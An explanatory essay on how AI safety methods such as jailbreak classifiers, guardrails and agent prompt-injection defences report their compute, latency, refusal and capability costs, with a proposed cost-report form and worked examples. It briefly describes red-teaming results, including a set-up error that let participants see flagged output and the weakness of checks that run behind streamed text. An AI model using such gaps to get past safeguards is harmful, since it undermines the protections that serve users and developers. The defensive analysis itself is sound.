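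Schwartz and colleagues asked authors to report the total FLOPs behind a result, including the tuning runs. They found problems with the other measures they considered. Carbon emissions depend on the local power grid, while electricity use and running time depend on the hardware. The number of parameters doesn't depend on hardware, but two models of the same size can do very different amounts of work. FLOPs can be calculated from the additions and multiplications in the model, so two laboratories with different chips should get the same figure. They acknowledged that FLOPs ignore memory use and that a wasteful implementation can raise the count.

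FLOPs caught on, at least in computer vision. Two years after *Green AI*, *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) called them the most common cost measure in many papers. But authors mostly used them to report the cost of running a model (E). *Green AI* had wanted the total cost of a result, which also depends on the size of the training dataset (D) and the number of hyperparameter experiments (H).

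### Show Your Work and the tuning budget

*Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) dealt with H more directly. If authors report only their best score, a method that they tuned 100 times has an unfair advantage over one that they tuned five times. Dodge and colleagues proposed reporting the best score a reader could expect after k random trials:

expected best of k = Σ v × [P(V ≤ v)^k − P(V < v)^k]

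V is the score of one random trial, and the sum runs over every observed score v. P(V ≤ v)^k is the probability that all k trials score v or less. Subtracting the probability that they all score less than v leaves the probability that the best score is exactly v.

Suppose safety method A scores 80 with any settings, while method B scores 90 with one setting in ten and 70 with the rest. If k settings are tried at random for B, the chance that none of them is a good one is 0.9^k, so B's expected best score is 90 − 20 × 0.9^k.

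| Trials | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 72.0 |
| 5 | 80 | 78.2 |
| 7 | 80 | 80.4 |
| 20 | 80 | 87.6 |

A developer who can run only five trials should choose A, even though a paper that reported only the best scores would show B ten points ahead. This matters for safety training because a developer has to find new settings for its own model, and each trial on a frontier model may be expensive.

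The curve largely disappeared when conferences turned the proposal into a checklist. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023) list the checklist's items in standardised wording in *Reproducibility in NLP*. The item they label "expected performance" covers summary statistics, such as a mean and error bars, and a separate item covers the number of tuning trials. An author could report both without giving readers enough information to draw the curve.

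### Three transformers and three rankings

Dehghani and colleagues show why one measure of cost is rarely enough. They compared three versions of the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models:

- A standard transformer has separate parameters in each layer and uses all of them for every token.
- A Universal Transformer uses one set of parameters over and over, as if every layer were the same.
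- A Switch Transformer is a mixture of experts. It divides part of each layer into many experts and sends each token to just one of them.

The comparison is easier to follow with some invented numbers. Suppose each model has 12 layers, and the Switch Transformer divides every layer completely into 16 experts. At 2 FLOPs per parameter used, and ignoring attention and the work of choosing an expert, the sizes are:

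| Model | FLOPs per token, if all have 120 million parameters | Parameters, if all use 240 million FLOPs per token |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 240 million | 120 million |
| Universal | 2,880 million | 10 million |
| Switch | 15 million | 1,920 million |

Researchers often give competing models the same number of parameters to make a comparison fair. Here, equal parameter counts would give the Universal Transformer 192 times as much computation per token as the Switch Transformer, so it ought to predict better. If all three models used the same FLOPs instead, the Switch Transformer would have 192 times as many parameters as the Universal Transformer and would probably predict better.

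Dehghani and colleagues found that the Universal Transformer was close to the best for quality at a given number of parameters, while the Switch Transformer did poorly. When they plotted quality against FLOPs or throughput instead, the Switch Transformer offered a very good trade-off and the Universal Transformer a bad one. An author could therefore publish only the chart that favoured their model, even though every number in it was accurate.

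FLOPs can also be a poor measure of speed. A mixture of experts gains less in speed than it saves in FLOPs because it spends time routing tokens and can't batch its work as efficiently. The gap is larger for models with scattered zero weights, as OpenAI found with its weight-sparse transformers.

Dehghani and colleagues also criticise papers that claim to almost match a rival method's quality with far less training. The rival's developers may have tuned it for the best final score, and could have reached a slightly lower score much sooner if they had aimed for that. The same doubt applies to a safety paper that claims nearly as much protection with a tenth of the training compute. A fair test would tune both methods for the smaller budget.

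The main conclusion from work on efficiency reporting in machine learning is that no single cost measure is sufficient. Safety papers can therefore report costs in separate columns, as the security, efficiency and utility framework for jailbreak guardrails did.

### Why fewer FLOPs may not save any time

*The Framework Tax* (Fernandez, Kahn and colleagues, 2023) measured how much time software takes to send instructions to a GPU. In PyTorch, the usual software for research, the CPU sends the GPU one operation after another, and sending each one takes a small, fixed amount of time. With a large batch, each operation keeps the GPU busy long enough for the CPU to send the next, but with one short input, the GPU finishes quickly and sits idle until the next operation arrives.

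A rough formula for the resulting delay is:

latency ≈ the larger of (number of operations × time to send each one) and (time the GPU needs for the arithmetic)

If a model has 300 operations that each take 10 microseconds to send, sending them all takes 3 milliseconds. If the arithmetic takes 1 millisecond, the user waits about 3 milliseconds, and halving the FLOPs doesn't shorten the wait. With a batch large enough to need 10 milliseconds of arithmetic, halving the FLOPs would save 5 milliseconds.

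Fernandez and colleagues tested language and image models in three kinds of software and found that, with small inputs, latency stayed the same as the amount of computation grew. Adding layers slowed a model down because each layer meant more operations to send to the GPU, but making the model wider didn't, because the number of operations stayed the same. The Funnel Transformer, which shortens its input as it goes, did less arithmetic than BERT but ran slower.

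Better software recovers much of the lost time. Two systems that prepare the whole model in advance were 34% and 71% faster on average than PyTorch for single inputs at half precision. With large batches, the difference almost disappeared. Faster chips make the problem worse, because they finish the arithmetic sooner while the time spent sending them work stays the same.

This matters for small safety classifiers such as Prompt Guard, which has 86 million parameters and is roughly the size of the BERT model in these tests. If it screens one prompt at a time, its delay may have little to do with its FLOPs, and a researcher who times it in PyTorch may measure a longer delay than a company with faster software would. A safety paper could therefore understate the delay by reporting only FLOPs, or overstate it by reporting only seconds.

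### What a "yes" on the checklist means

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has required authors to complete a reproducibility checklist since 2019. Authors must now state whether their paper gives enough information about computing resources to reproduce each experiment, including processor type, memory and running time.

Under the guidelines, authors who answer "yes" should give the compute for each run and an estimate of the total. They should also disclose whether the whole project used more compute than the reported experiments, for example on failed attempts. This disclosure covers some of the H in the *Green AI* equation. Authors may answer "no" if they give a reason. The question doesn't require FLOPs, a comparison with an undefended model, or any estimate of the resources needed in use.

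ACL Rolling Review, which runs peer review for the language-processing conferences, says its current checklist is largely based on the 2021 NeurIPS checklist, the one from *Show Your Work* and another on the use of data. Under its compute question, authors report model size, computational budget and computing infrastructure.

An older version, NAACL's 2021 *Reproducibility Checklist*, came closer to what a developer needs. It asked for the average running time of each model or algorithm, "or estimated energy cost". An author who reported running times with and without a defence would have shown readers how much the defence slowed the model. But one paper could report hours and another kilowatt-hours, and readers can't convert between them without knowing how much power the machine used.

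### How well authors complied

Magnusson and colleagues studied 10,405 checklists from four language-processing conferences in 2020 and 2021. Authors had to fill in the checklist but didn't have to put the information it asked about in their papers. They answered "yes" to 62.7% of the questions.

The checklist may have improved reporting. Magnusson and colleagues compared reporting rates after conferences introduced the checklist with those from an earlier manual check of 50 papers from 2018. Rates were higher for eight of the ten items covered by both. But the later rates are based on authors' own claims, which are probably too generous. At NeurIPS in 2019, 38.8% of authors said they had made their code available, but at least one reviewer confirmed it for only 27.7%. If authors overstate their reporting of compute as much, a good part of the improvement could be false.

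After the initial rise, the rates barely moved, differing by an average of 2.2 percentage points between conferences. Among submissions that didn't share code, only 29.8% reported every item on compute efficiency and 21.2% reported none. Readers most need the figures for these papers because they can't run the code and measure its efficiency themselves.

*Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) is a similar study of 3,214 papers at EMNLP 2025, another large conference on natural language processing. The checklist's section on experiments, which includes the compute question, had some of the highest rates of "yes" answers. Authors were much less likely to say that they had discussed the risks of their work or the treatment of human participants.

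The explanations for "no" answers were poor. In the conference's main track, 44.9% were empty or at most ten words long, though a short explanation can be a good one. About 15.5% of main-track checklists contained contradictory answers, such as "no" to a general question and "yes" to a more specific one that depended on it. The paper's abstract gives 6%, without explaining the difference. Explanations were better in the experiments section than in the others, so the answers about compute are probably among the checklist's more reliable ones.

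A "yes" answer must include a reference to a section of the paper, which makes it easier to check than the older anonymous answers. Jinnath and Zhao linked these references to the text but didn't test whether the text answered the questions. They did notice that it sometimes didn't, at least for the question on risks.

### The audit of 240 papers

Compute reporting looks less complete in the papers themselves. In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) searched 13,921 papers from ACL, EMNLP and NAACL for the GPUs used. Between 2020 and 2025, the share that named a recognisable GPU model rose from about 30% to 57%, and the share that also said how many GPUs were used rose from about 15% to 49%.

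This is progress, and the measurement doesn't rely on authors' claims about their own papers. Checklists may have helped, but the study includes no comparable conference without one. Language models also became much larger over those years, which gave authors more reason to mention hardware. Some papers that name no GPU may have used only models run by outside companies, so the target should not be 100%.

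The hardware alone says very little about cost. Eight A100 chips running for ten minutes use 1.3 GPU-hours, and the same eight running for 30 days use 5,760. To calculate the total, a reader needs three numbers:

GPU-hours = number of GPUs × hours per run × number of runs

To check how often papers supplied the missing numbers, Chen and colleagues read the hardware passages by hand in 240 papers that named their GPUs, 15 from each combination of conference and year. They found a duration, a number of runs, a token count or something similar in 92 of the papers (38.3%).

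Even the 92 papers' compute figures weren't directly comparable. One paper might give the length of a run but not the number of runs, while another might give token use but no time. Chen and colleagues concluded that calculating GPU-hours would require extra assumptions, and decided not to estimate compute use for the whole collection.

The 38.3% could be too low because it is based only on passages that software had picked out as mentioning GPUs, so a running time in a table elsewhere in the paper wouldn't count. With 240 papers, there is also a sampling error of about six percentage points either way. About half the papers in the whole collection name a GPU model. If the 38.3% rate holds for those papers, roughly one paper in five across the collection gives both the hardware and some indication of how much it was used.

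The contrasting results of the two 2025–2026 studies are compatible because an author can truthfully answer "yes" to a question about computing resources after writing only "we used eight A100s". Authors can satisfy the checklist by including some information, and a GPU's name is the easiest to supply.

GPU-hours are an imperfect measure of computation. For example, the data filter in *Deep Ignorance* took a far larger share of machine time than of FLOPs.

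### Plotting accuracy against cost

Researchers who test AI agents have instead measured costs directly. In *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues argued that agent benchmarks should report cost alongside accuracy. An agent can often raise its score by trying again, so ranking agents by score alone may favor those that spent the most. On a set of programming problems, they found that simple strategies such as retrying could match elaborate agents for much less money.

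The charts plot each agent's cost against its accuracy and mark the Pareto frontier. An agent is on the frontier if no other agent does better on one measure without doing worse on the other. A developer who cares only about cost and accuracy can ignore every agent that isn't on it.

The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), from many of the same researchers, applied this to nine models on nine benchmarks. The team made 21,730 runs for about $40,000, or just under $2 a run. Because one team ran everything with the same software, the figures are much easier to compare than those that separate authors report for their own work.

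The frontier changes if the horizontal axis shows tokens instead of dollars, because companies charge very different prices per token. Three invented agents show how this can happen:

| Agent | Accuracy | Tokens per task | Price per million tokens | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, cheap model | 62% | 200,000 | $0.50 | 10 cents |
| B, expensive model | 60% | 50,000 | $5 | 25 cents |
| C, expensive model with more reasoning | 70% | 100,000 | $5 | 50 cents |

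When usage is measured in dollars, A and C are on the frontier, and B is off it because A is cheaper and more accurate. When usage is measured in tokens, B and C are on the frontier, and A is off it because C scores higher with half as many tokens. A customer who pays per token should use the dollar chart.

Dollar figures go out of date whenever a company changes its prices, and they include profit margins, as Anthropic's 23.7% estimate for its classifiers did. Token counts stay valid longer but don't distinguish a small model's tokens from a large model's. Publishing input tokens, output tokens and the model's name lets readers calculate the cost at current prices. The frontier developer would want a third chart, in compute or machine time, because it doesn't pay its own list prices.

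A chart for a safety method also needs to show protection, which is harder to measure well than cost. In He and colleagues' tests of agent defences, AttriGuard would displace CaMeL from the frontier, but the tests used a fixed set of attacks. A developer who discarded every defence off the frontier might discard the one that would work best against a new attack.

### Reproducing a paper and deploying its method

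The leaderboards come closest to producing comparable efficiency figures, because one team measures every system on the same tasks. FLOP counts are also comparable if authors count the same operations, but they don't predict latency. The conference checklists have mainly led authors to disclose more about their hardware, though readers usually can't work out from this how much compute was used.

Even if compliance improved, developers would still lack information they want about safety methods, because the checklists cover what it takes to reproduce the paper rather than what it takes to use the method. For a defence that runs on every request, the main requirement is the extra compute per request, so D and H in the *Green AI* equation matter much less. Schwartz and colleagues recognised this distinction, noting that efficient training can save more during research and efficient inference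 more in production.

The compute used in an experiment can differ greatly from the compute needed to run the method it tests. Suppose a team tests SmoothLLM on 100 adversarial prompts. According to the times in that paper's appendix, the GCG attack needs about 90 minutes on an A100 to find each adversarial string, or 150 GPU-hours in all. The defence then takes about four seconds per prompt, or 0.11 GPU-hours in all. Reporting a total of 150 GPU-hours would fairly answer the checklist question, but more than 99.9% of that compute went to the attack. If the defence were ten times slower, the total would rise by less than 1%, while a company would need ten times as many machines to run it.

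For training methods, the total can instead overstate the compute a developer would need. A paper might compare 20 versions of a safety method and report the compute for all of them, but a developer who adopts the best version needs to train only that one. Reporting each run separately, as the NeurIPS guidelines already recommend, would let the developer find the relevant figure. A paper on an inference-time defence would also have to report the defence's compute separately from the attack's, and include the latency of the same requests without the defence.

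## What a cost report would need for a developer to decide

A developer deciding whether to adopt a safety method has to weigh its costs against the harm it prevents, and conference checklists don't ask for most of those costs. The table shows which figures exist for eight cases from earlier sections. "Reported" means a developer could use the figure as published. "Partly" means the figure covers only some of the cost, stands in for the real measure or has an unsuitable baseline. "None" means the method shouldn't add that cost. Under model scale, "reported" means the paper gives the sizes of the models it tested, and "partly" means it leaves out some or all of them.

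| Case | Training compute | Inference overhead | Latency | Throughput | Capability delta | False refusals | Model scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | reported | none | none | none | reported | absent | reported |
| Filtering biology data | reported | none | none | none | reported | absent | reported |
| Thirteen guardrails, one test | absent | absent | reported | absent | absent | reported | reported |
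| Eleven jailbreak defences, one test | absent | partly | reported | absent | reported | reported | reported |
| Anthropic's 2025 classifiers | absent | partly | absent | absent | none | reported | partly |
| Anthropic's 2026 classifiers | absent | partly | absent | absent | none | reported | partly |
| CaMeL, as tested by others | none | partly | reported | absent | reported | absent | partly |
| GPT-4 autoencoder | partly | absent | absent | absent | partly | absent | partly |

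The two training methods come closest to a full row, missing only a figure for false refusals. The other six all add computation while the model runs, but none has a throughput figure and only three give latency in seconds. Researchers seem to report the most obvious cost of their kind of method and overlook the rest. For example, papers on training methods give training compute, but papers on classifiers don't say how much compute it took to train the classifiers.

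The cases also differ in who did the measuring. Outside researchers timed defences and counted tokens, but mostly on small models or through another company's service. Anthropic measured refusals on real traffic with a frontier model, but gave the overhead only as a ratio. No case reports a delay in seconds measured on real traffic.

Even Anthropic's ratios use different baselines. Cunningham and colleagues report that their last-generation classifiers guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, while the exchange classifier and the cascade guarded Claude Opus 4. They argue that this change hardly affects the robustness comparison, because robustness depends mainly on the classifier. But it does affect any overhead given as a share of the guarded model's compute.

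### A one-page cost report

The form below is this reference's proposal, not an existing standard. Authors would fill it in once for each version of a method and put the version, date and serving software at the top.

| Field | Unit | Baseline | Workload and hardware | Model sizes | Measured or extrapolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | FLOPs and chip-hours, for the final run and the whole project | Same model trained without the method | Tokens, chip type, number of runs | Every size trained | Final run measured, larger models extrapolated |
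| Inference overhead | % of FLOPs, plus input and output tokens for each model used | Same requests without the method | Harmless requests, mean prompt and answer lengths, caching | At least two main models, and every checker | Tokens measured, FLOPs calculated |
| Latency | Seconds to first token, per later token and to full answer; median and slowest 1% | Same machine and load without the method | Harmless requests that the method allows, chip type, load | At least two | Measured |
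| Throughput | Tokens or requests per second within a stated latency limit | Same chips, with both set-ups tuned equally | Busy server, chip type, batch size | At least one | Measured, or marked as missing |
| Capability delta | Points on each test, with the margin of error | Same model before the method | Reasoning, coding, and subjects close to the blocked one | At least two | Measured |
| False refusal rate | % of harmless requests | Rate without the method | Ordinary and borderline requests, threshold used | At least two | Measured |
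| Protection | Attack success rate, with the definition of success | Same attacks without the method | Standard and adaptive attacks | Same as above | Measured |
| Labour and upkeep | Hours and dollars, one-off and per model release | No safety work | Labels, red-teaming, retraining | Same as above | Past work measured, later releases estimated |

The most important rule is that all the figures in a cost report should come from the same version of the method. The headline figures for Anthropic's 2025 classifiers came from different versions. An author who has tested two versions should fill in a separate form for each.

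A cost report needs inference overhead for at least two model sizes, because one size can't show which part of the overhead stays fixed as the model grows. Two sizes let a developer fit a line, and a third would show whether the overhead actually grows linearly. The last column shows whether a figure was measured on a server or calculated. For example, it would list the 23.7% overhead that Sharma and colleagues reported as calculated from sampled traffic and list prices.

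Authors should also say whether the user's answer waits for the check, because this affects protection as well as delay. In the 2025 red-teaming, an error in Anthropic's set-up let participants see up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic traced it to this error. A check that runs just behind the text has a similar weakness by design, because users can see some text before it is checked. Readers would overrate the check's low latency if the cost report left this out.

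Many methods have a setting that trades compute, latency or capability against protection, so results for a single setting may leave out a better choice. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes and found that robustness consistently rose with size. Cunningham and colleagues plotted attack success against compute as they varied the share of exchanges the probe passed to the larger classifier. With a curve like that, or even two points on it, a developer can pick the setting that suits its budget.

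### One decision, worked through

Suppose a developer spends $1 billion a year on serving its models and earns $3 billion in revenue. It releases two models a year, and building a set of classifiers for each release costs $5 million. These figures are invented, but the overhead and refusal rates come from Anthropic's two systems. The 2025 classifiers had 23.7% overhead and 0.38% extra refusals, and the 2026 ones had 0.8% and 0.05%. The 0.8% is based on the assumption that Anthropic's last-generation classifiers had the same overhead as the 2025 system.

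yearly cost = S × o + R × r + R × k + n × B

S is the serving cost, o the inference overhead, R the revenue, r the share of requests the method refuses, and k the share of revenue lost because answers are worse or slower. B is the cost of building the defence for one model, and n is the number of models released each year.

| | 2025 classifiers | 2026 classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Extra compute (S × o) | $237 million | $8 million |
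| Refused requests (R × r), at most | $11.4 million | $1.5 million |
| Building the classifiers (n × B), invented | $10 million | $10 million |
| Worse or slower answers (R × k) | unknown | unknown |
| Total without the unknown | $258 million | $19.5 million |

Building the classifiers accounts for 4% of the older system's total cost but more than half of the newer one's. The build cost, which is unpublished, therefore matters more as runtime overhead falls.

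The refusal figures count every refused request's share of revenue as lost, which usually overstates the loss. A monthly subscriber still pays after a refusal, and a customer who pays by the token may rephrase the request and try again. Some refused requests are also ones the developer doesn't want to answer.

But $11.4 million is the maximum only if refusals don't drive any customers away, because a customer who leaves takes all their spending elsewhere. About 250 organisations each spend $10 million or more a year with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Losing one of them would cost almost as much as the whole $11.4 million. The classifiers' extra refusals fall more heavily on chemistry questions, so a drug company is more likely to leave than an insurer.

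Anthropic's 2025 announcement reports that the measured rise in refusals was not statistically significant. Even if the true rise were at the top of its likely range, the added refusals would cost this developer only about $17 million, which hardly matters beside the $237 million for compute.

### Which missing figure could change the decision

Choosing between the two generations of classifiers is easy, even with the gaps in the reporting. The newer system costs about $239 million less. If its overhead on a cheaper model were 5%, as a less favourable estimate suggests, it would still save about $197 million. Worse or slower answers from the newer system would have to reduce the developer's revenue by 8% to cancel the $239 million saving.

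A developer may also compare the newer classifiers with a method that has no runtime overhead. Suppose a new kind of safety fine-tuning gives the same protection and costs $3 million per release, or $6 million a year. If its paper reports only compute, it looks $13.5 million a year cheaper than the classifiers. But if it makes the model slightly worse and the developer loses more than 0.45% of its revenue as a result, the loss exceeds the savings and the classifiers are the better choice.

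An unreported change in capability could therefore reverse this decision, and an ordinary benchmark might not measure it precisely enough to settle the matter. On a test of 1,000 questions where the model scores 80%, the margin of error is about 2.5 points either way. Running both versions on the same questions makes the comparison more precise. If one version is right and the other wrong on 5% of the questions, the margin on the difference is about 1.4 points. The developer would still have to guess how much revenue it loses for each lost point, so it might learn more by offering the modified model to a small share of its customers.

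Throughput could reverse the decision to use the older classifiers at all. The $237 million assumes that the developer can buy more chips at the usual price. If it can't, and the overhead takes up a matching share of the chips it has, it serves fewer customers:

lost revenue = R × (1 − 1 ÷ (1 + o))

With the older classifiers, which add 23.7% overhead, a developer with no spare chips can serve 81% as many requests as it could without them, and could lose up to $575 million in revenue. At 0.8% overhead, it could lose up to $24 million. A developer that valued the protection at $400 million a year would adopt the older classifiers if it had spare chips, but not otherwise.

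A shortage like this is realistic. In its 2026 IPO filing, Anthropic said it has consistently operated where "customer demand exceeds available compute", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. When demand exceeds its own capacity, Anthropic buys short-term compute, which usually costs more per unit. The extra compute for a safety check could therefore be among the most expensive that a developer buys.

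The same filing allows a check on the invented inputs. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving customers and earned $16.29 billion. Revenue was nearly seven times the serving cost, compared with three times in the example. Applying the same percentages to those six months gives:

| | 2025 classifiers | 2026 classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Extra compute | $564 million | $19 million |
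| Refused requests, at most | $62 million | $8 million |
| Each 1% of revenue lost to worse or slower answers | $163 million | $163 million |

These figures don't estimate what Anthropic pays, because the percentages come from particular models and samples of traffic, and the serving cost probably already includes any classifiers that Anthropic runs. But the table shows that, for a company with this much revenue per dollar of serving cost, losing even a few customers can cost more than the extra compute. With the newer classifiers, losing 0.12% of revenue would match the cost of that compute. Such a developer should care more about a missing capability delta or false refusal rate than about whether the overhead is 0.8% or 1%.

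### What the protection is worth

A cost is too high or low only in relation to what it buys. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) extends the usual cost function for tokens with two security terms, spending on defence and the losses a company should expect from attacks. A developer gains from a defence if it reduces the expected losses by more than the defence costs:

yearly cost < reduction in the yearly chance of harm × size of the harm

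Suppose a successful attack would do $100 billion of damage, which is another invented figure. The newer classifiers, which cost $19.5 million a year, are worthwhile if they reduce the yearly chance of that attack by at least 0.02 percentage points, or about 1 in 5,000. The older ones, which cost $258 million a year, have to reduce it by at least 0.26 points, or about 1 in 390.

The developer might not bear most of that damage. If lawsuits, fines and lost customers would cost it $5 billion, and it counts only its own losses, the newer classifiers need to reduce the chance of the damage by 0.4 percentage points to justify their cost, and the older ones by about 5. So a defence whose benefit to the public exceeds its cost can still be a poor investment for the company that has to run it. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* makes a related point by listing losses that spread through shared infrastructure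 among the costs of insecure agents.

None of the eight cases includes an estimate of how much the method reduces the chance of harm, and the attack success rate is not a substitute. Cutting that rate from 86% to 5% doesn't lower the chance of a chemical attack by 81 points, because very few people want to carry one out and most who do would fail for other reasons. The developer has to make its own estimate, which will probably be much less certain than any of the costs.

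### How developers are said to weigh cost

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total compute in some recent launches, which shows how much compute a developer has been willing to devote to it. An internal model called Safety Reasoner does this work by reading a written safety policy and reasoning about whether a piece of content breaks it.

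OpenAI doesn't define "total compute". If the total includes both the safety reasoning and the models it checks, then the safety reasoning uses 16 of every 100 units and everything else uses 84. The overhead by this reference's measure would be 16 ÷ 84, or 19%. That isn't far below the 23.7% that Cunningham and colleagues said had limited the usefulness of Anthropic's earlier system.

The two companies may not disagree, though, since OpenAI's 16% was a peak. OpenAI often launches with stricter policies and a relatively large amount of compute for checking, then adjusts the policies once it understands the risks in use. In the worked example, an overhead of 19% would cost $190 million over a full year but about $32 million over two months. A cost report for a method like this should include how long the developer expects to need it at full strength.

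OpenAI also describes how it limits Safety Reasoner's compute and latency. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers first pick out the relevant content, and Safety Reasoner examines only that. In some cases it runs after the user has started to see the answer, so that the user doesn't wait. OpenAI says the advantages of reasoning "sometimes more than justify" the added compute and latency. It also says that a classifier that needs less compute can still do better on complex risks if it is trained on tens of thousands of good examples.

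This selective approach can make even a very expensive method affordable. The usual argument against compute-heavy safety is that a competitor who skips it can charge less, but that assumes the developer applies the method to everything. If it treats only some tasks, then:

overall overhead = share of compute treated × (cost multiple − 1)

A method that makes a task use 100 times as much compute adds only 9.9% to total compute if the treated tasks account for 0.1% of ordinary compute. A developer might reserve the method for tasks such as work on its own frontier models or moving a large company's main database. The developer could also arrange the work so that the dangerous steps are few and separate, as companies do when they let only a few employees make payments from the bank account.

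If a method uses 100 times the normal compute, applying it to tasks that account for 1% of compute adds 99% to the total, nearly doubling it. The overhead depends on the tasks' share of compute, not their share of the number of tasks. Moving a large database takes far more steps than answering a question, so the riskiest 0.1% of tasks might use 2% of the compute, and the overhead would then be 198%.

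The system that selects risky tasks for the safety method can also miss some, and an attacker will try to make a dangerous task look ordinary. If the system misses a fifth of the risky tasks, the method can protect at most the other four-fifths. A cost report should therefore separately give the cost per task the method is applied to, the share of compute it is applied to, and the share of risky tasks missed.

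Nobody outside the companies can say how often they decide by this kind of calculation. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* explains when such a calculation would describe their behaviour. In the model, a developer will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety, and chooses the measures that reduce risk most for the usefulness lost. People who want more safety can invent better methods, which move the Pareto frontier outwards, or persuade the developer to give up more usefulness.

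Redwood Research, which studies ways to control AI systems that may be working against their developers, thinks the model fits two situations. In the first, a developer is concerned about the risk but is in a hurry, perhaps because a more reckless competitor is a year behind. In the second, a developer is less concerned but will make concessions up to some fixed cost, for example because valuable employees might quit. If those employees choose the concessions, they will naturally ask for the measures that give the most safety for that cost. A one-page cost report would be useful in both situations.

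The model fails when the pressure comes from people with other beliefs or priorities, such as regulators, the public or poorly informed staff. The developer then has a reason to pick whatever satisfies them at the lowest cost, which may do little for safety. Its decision to adopt a measure can depend more on how easily outsiders can understand and verify the measure than on the measure's cost. Redwood Research thinks these cases may be more important than the ones the model fits.

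If that is right, cost reports will influence fewer decisions than the worked example suggests. They could still help, because a regulator or an employee who wants a particular defence can use published figures to judge a company's claim that the defence is too expensive. The essay still advises people who invent safety methods to pay attention to whether those methods will be very inconvenient and expensive. But the essay is one researcher's analysis, with no survey of companies or record of actual decisions.

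The essay also suggests a loss that the form doesn't cover. Developers use their own models for research, and a safety measure applied to that work might slow the whole company's progress by, say, 20%, a loss that revenue measures poorly.

Anthropic also uses the same chips for research and for serving customers. Of the $8.95 billion it spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use. If Anthropic kept serving the same number of customers and took the chips for a 23.7% overhead from that share, the share would shrink by at most 9.5%. A 0.8% overhead would shrink it by 0.3%.

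*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models this competition for chips. Its reference allocation, which is assumed and not based on a company's figures, gives 50% of compute to capability research, 45% to customers and 5% to safety research. With that split, a 23.7% overhead on the customers' share would take 10.7% of all compute, more than twice what safety research gets. An inefficient defence could therefore use chips that would improve safety more if they went to research.

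A company's public statements are also evidence, though weak. The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in the filing because it wants to look normal to investors. Companies also have reasons to exaggerate that willingness when they talk to regulators, so a published overhead is better evidence than either kind of statement.

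### Objections to standard reporting

University researchers can't test a method on a frontier model under heavy traffic, so a form that required this would exclude them. But they can provide most of what the form does require. *Think Twice Before You Act* compares its agent defence, Tool-Guard, with four others and with no defence on the same AgentDojo tasks. The totals below are for the whole benchmark without an attack.

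| Set-up | Tokens | Compared with no defence |
|---|---|---|
| Tool filtering | 0.49 million | 0.6× |
| No defence | 0.84 million | 1.0× |
| Tool-Guard | 1.22 million | 1.5× |
| Repeated prompt | 2.98 million | 3.5× |
| Progent | 3.07 million | 3.7× |
| Drift | 3.45 million | 4.1× |

The paper also times Tool-Guard against Progent, Drift and an undefended agent on each of AgentDojo's four groups of tasks. These measurements don't require a frontier developer's hardware, and they give the developer an undefended baseline. The token ratios may change on a larger model, and the throughput entry would stay blank. Labelling it "not measured" would still help the developer see which test to run first.

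A low token count can also be a sign that the agent is finishing fewer tasks. Tool filtering uses fewer tokens than no defence, perhaps because the agent has fewer tools to read about and use. The form lists capability next to cost so that a developer can judge whether using fewer tokens is really a saving.

Early costs fall with engineering, so a table printed today may put developers off a method whose costs will soon be low. The costs of Anthropic's classifiers fell this way, but readers could see the reductions only because the company reported the cost at each stage, even when a redesign raised it. With a date on the form, readers would know that the figures may be old.

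Reporting both FLOPs and chip-hours would show how much more efficiently a method could run. If it uses far more chip-hours than its FLOPs should require, like the data filter in *Deep Ignorance*, that suggests better software could remove much of the chip time. Engineering won't help as much with a method that has to run the main model six times, because the computation in each run is necessary.

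A defence can also look more expensive because the model it protects has become cheaper to run. Tom's Hardware reports Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 5.5 cut the cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, through a lower price and better efficiency. Suppose the whole reduction came from cheaper serving, and a safety check that added 1% to the cost of the older model still costs the same amount. Its overhead on the newer model would be 1% ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7%. This is another reason to report absolute costs as well as percentages.

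Cost tables might discourage valuable research. A reviewer who looked only at compute would reject OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, even though they may help researchers understand how models work. A Redwood Research essay gives some first-hand support for this concern. It says that thinking about what companies would accept led to better trade-offs, but may have biased its author towards small improvements and away from ways to cause major changes.

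Conferences could reduce this risk by using the form only for information and setting no limits on the figures. Authors could state whether they mean the method for immediate use or as a step towards something better, and reviewers could judge it accordingly. If papers leave the figures out, other researchers can't see where a promising method most needs to reduce compute, latency or capability loss. No study in the preceding sections measures whether cost tables discourage good work, so conferences would do well to make the form voluntary at first.

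Commercial secrecy is the most important objection for frontier models, because the developers with the best data also have the strongest reasons to withhold it. Anthropic's researchers have said they couldn't publish the true costs of their methods. The company's stock market filing has now disclosed total spending on serving customers, which weakens the case for keeping every figure secret. But the total doesn't show the cost of a single model or classifier, and the filing gives no breakdown by chip type and doesn't explain how Anthropic divides compute between research and customers.

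A company could fill in much of the form, including the added delay and the false refusal rate, while revealing very little. For inference overhead, it could publish a range, such as under 1%, 1–5%, 5–20% or over 20% of the cost of serving the guarded model. In the worked example, even those broad ranges would separate a defence that costs less than $10 million a year from one that costs more than $200 million.

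A range is only as reliable as the company that publishes it, so an outsider should ideally check it. Thezvi expects Anthropic to go ahead with embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company. Evaluators with access to the serving data could confirm the range without publishing the figures behind it.
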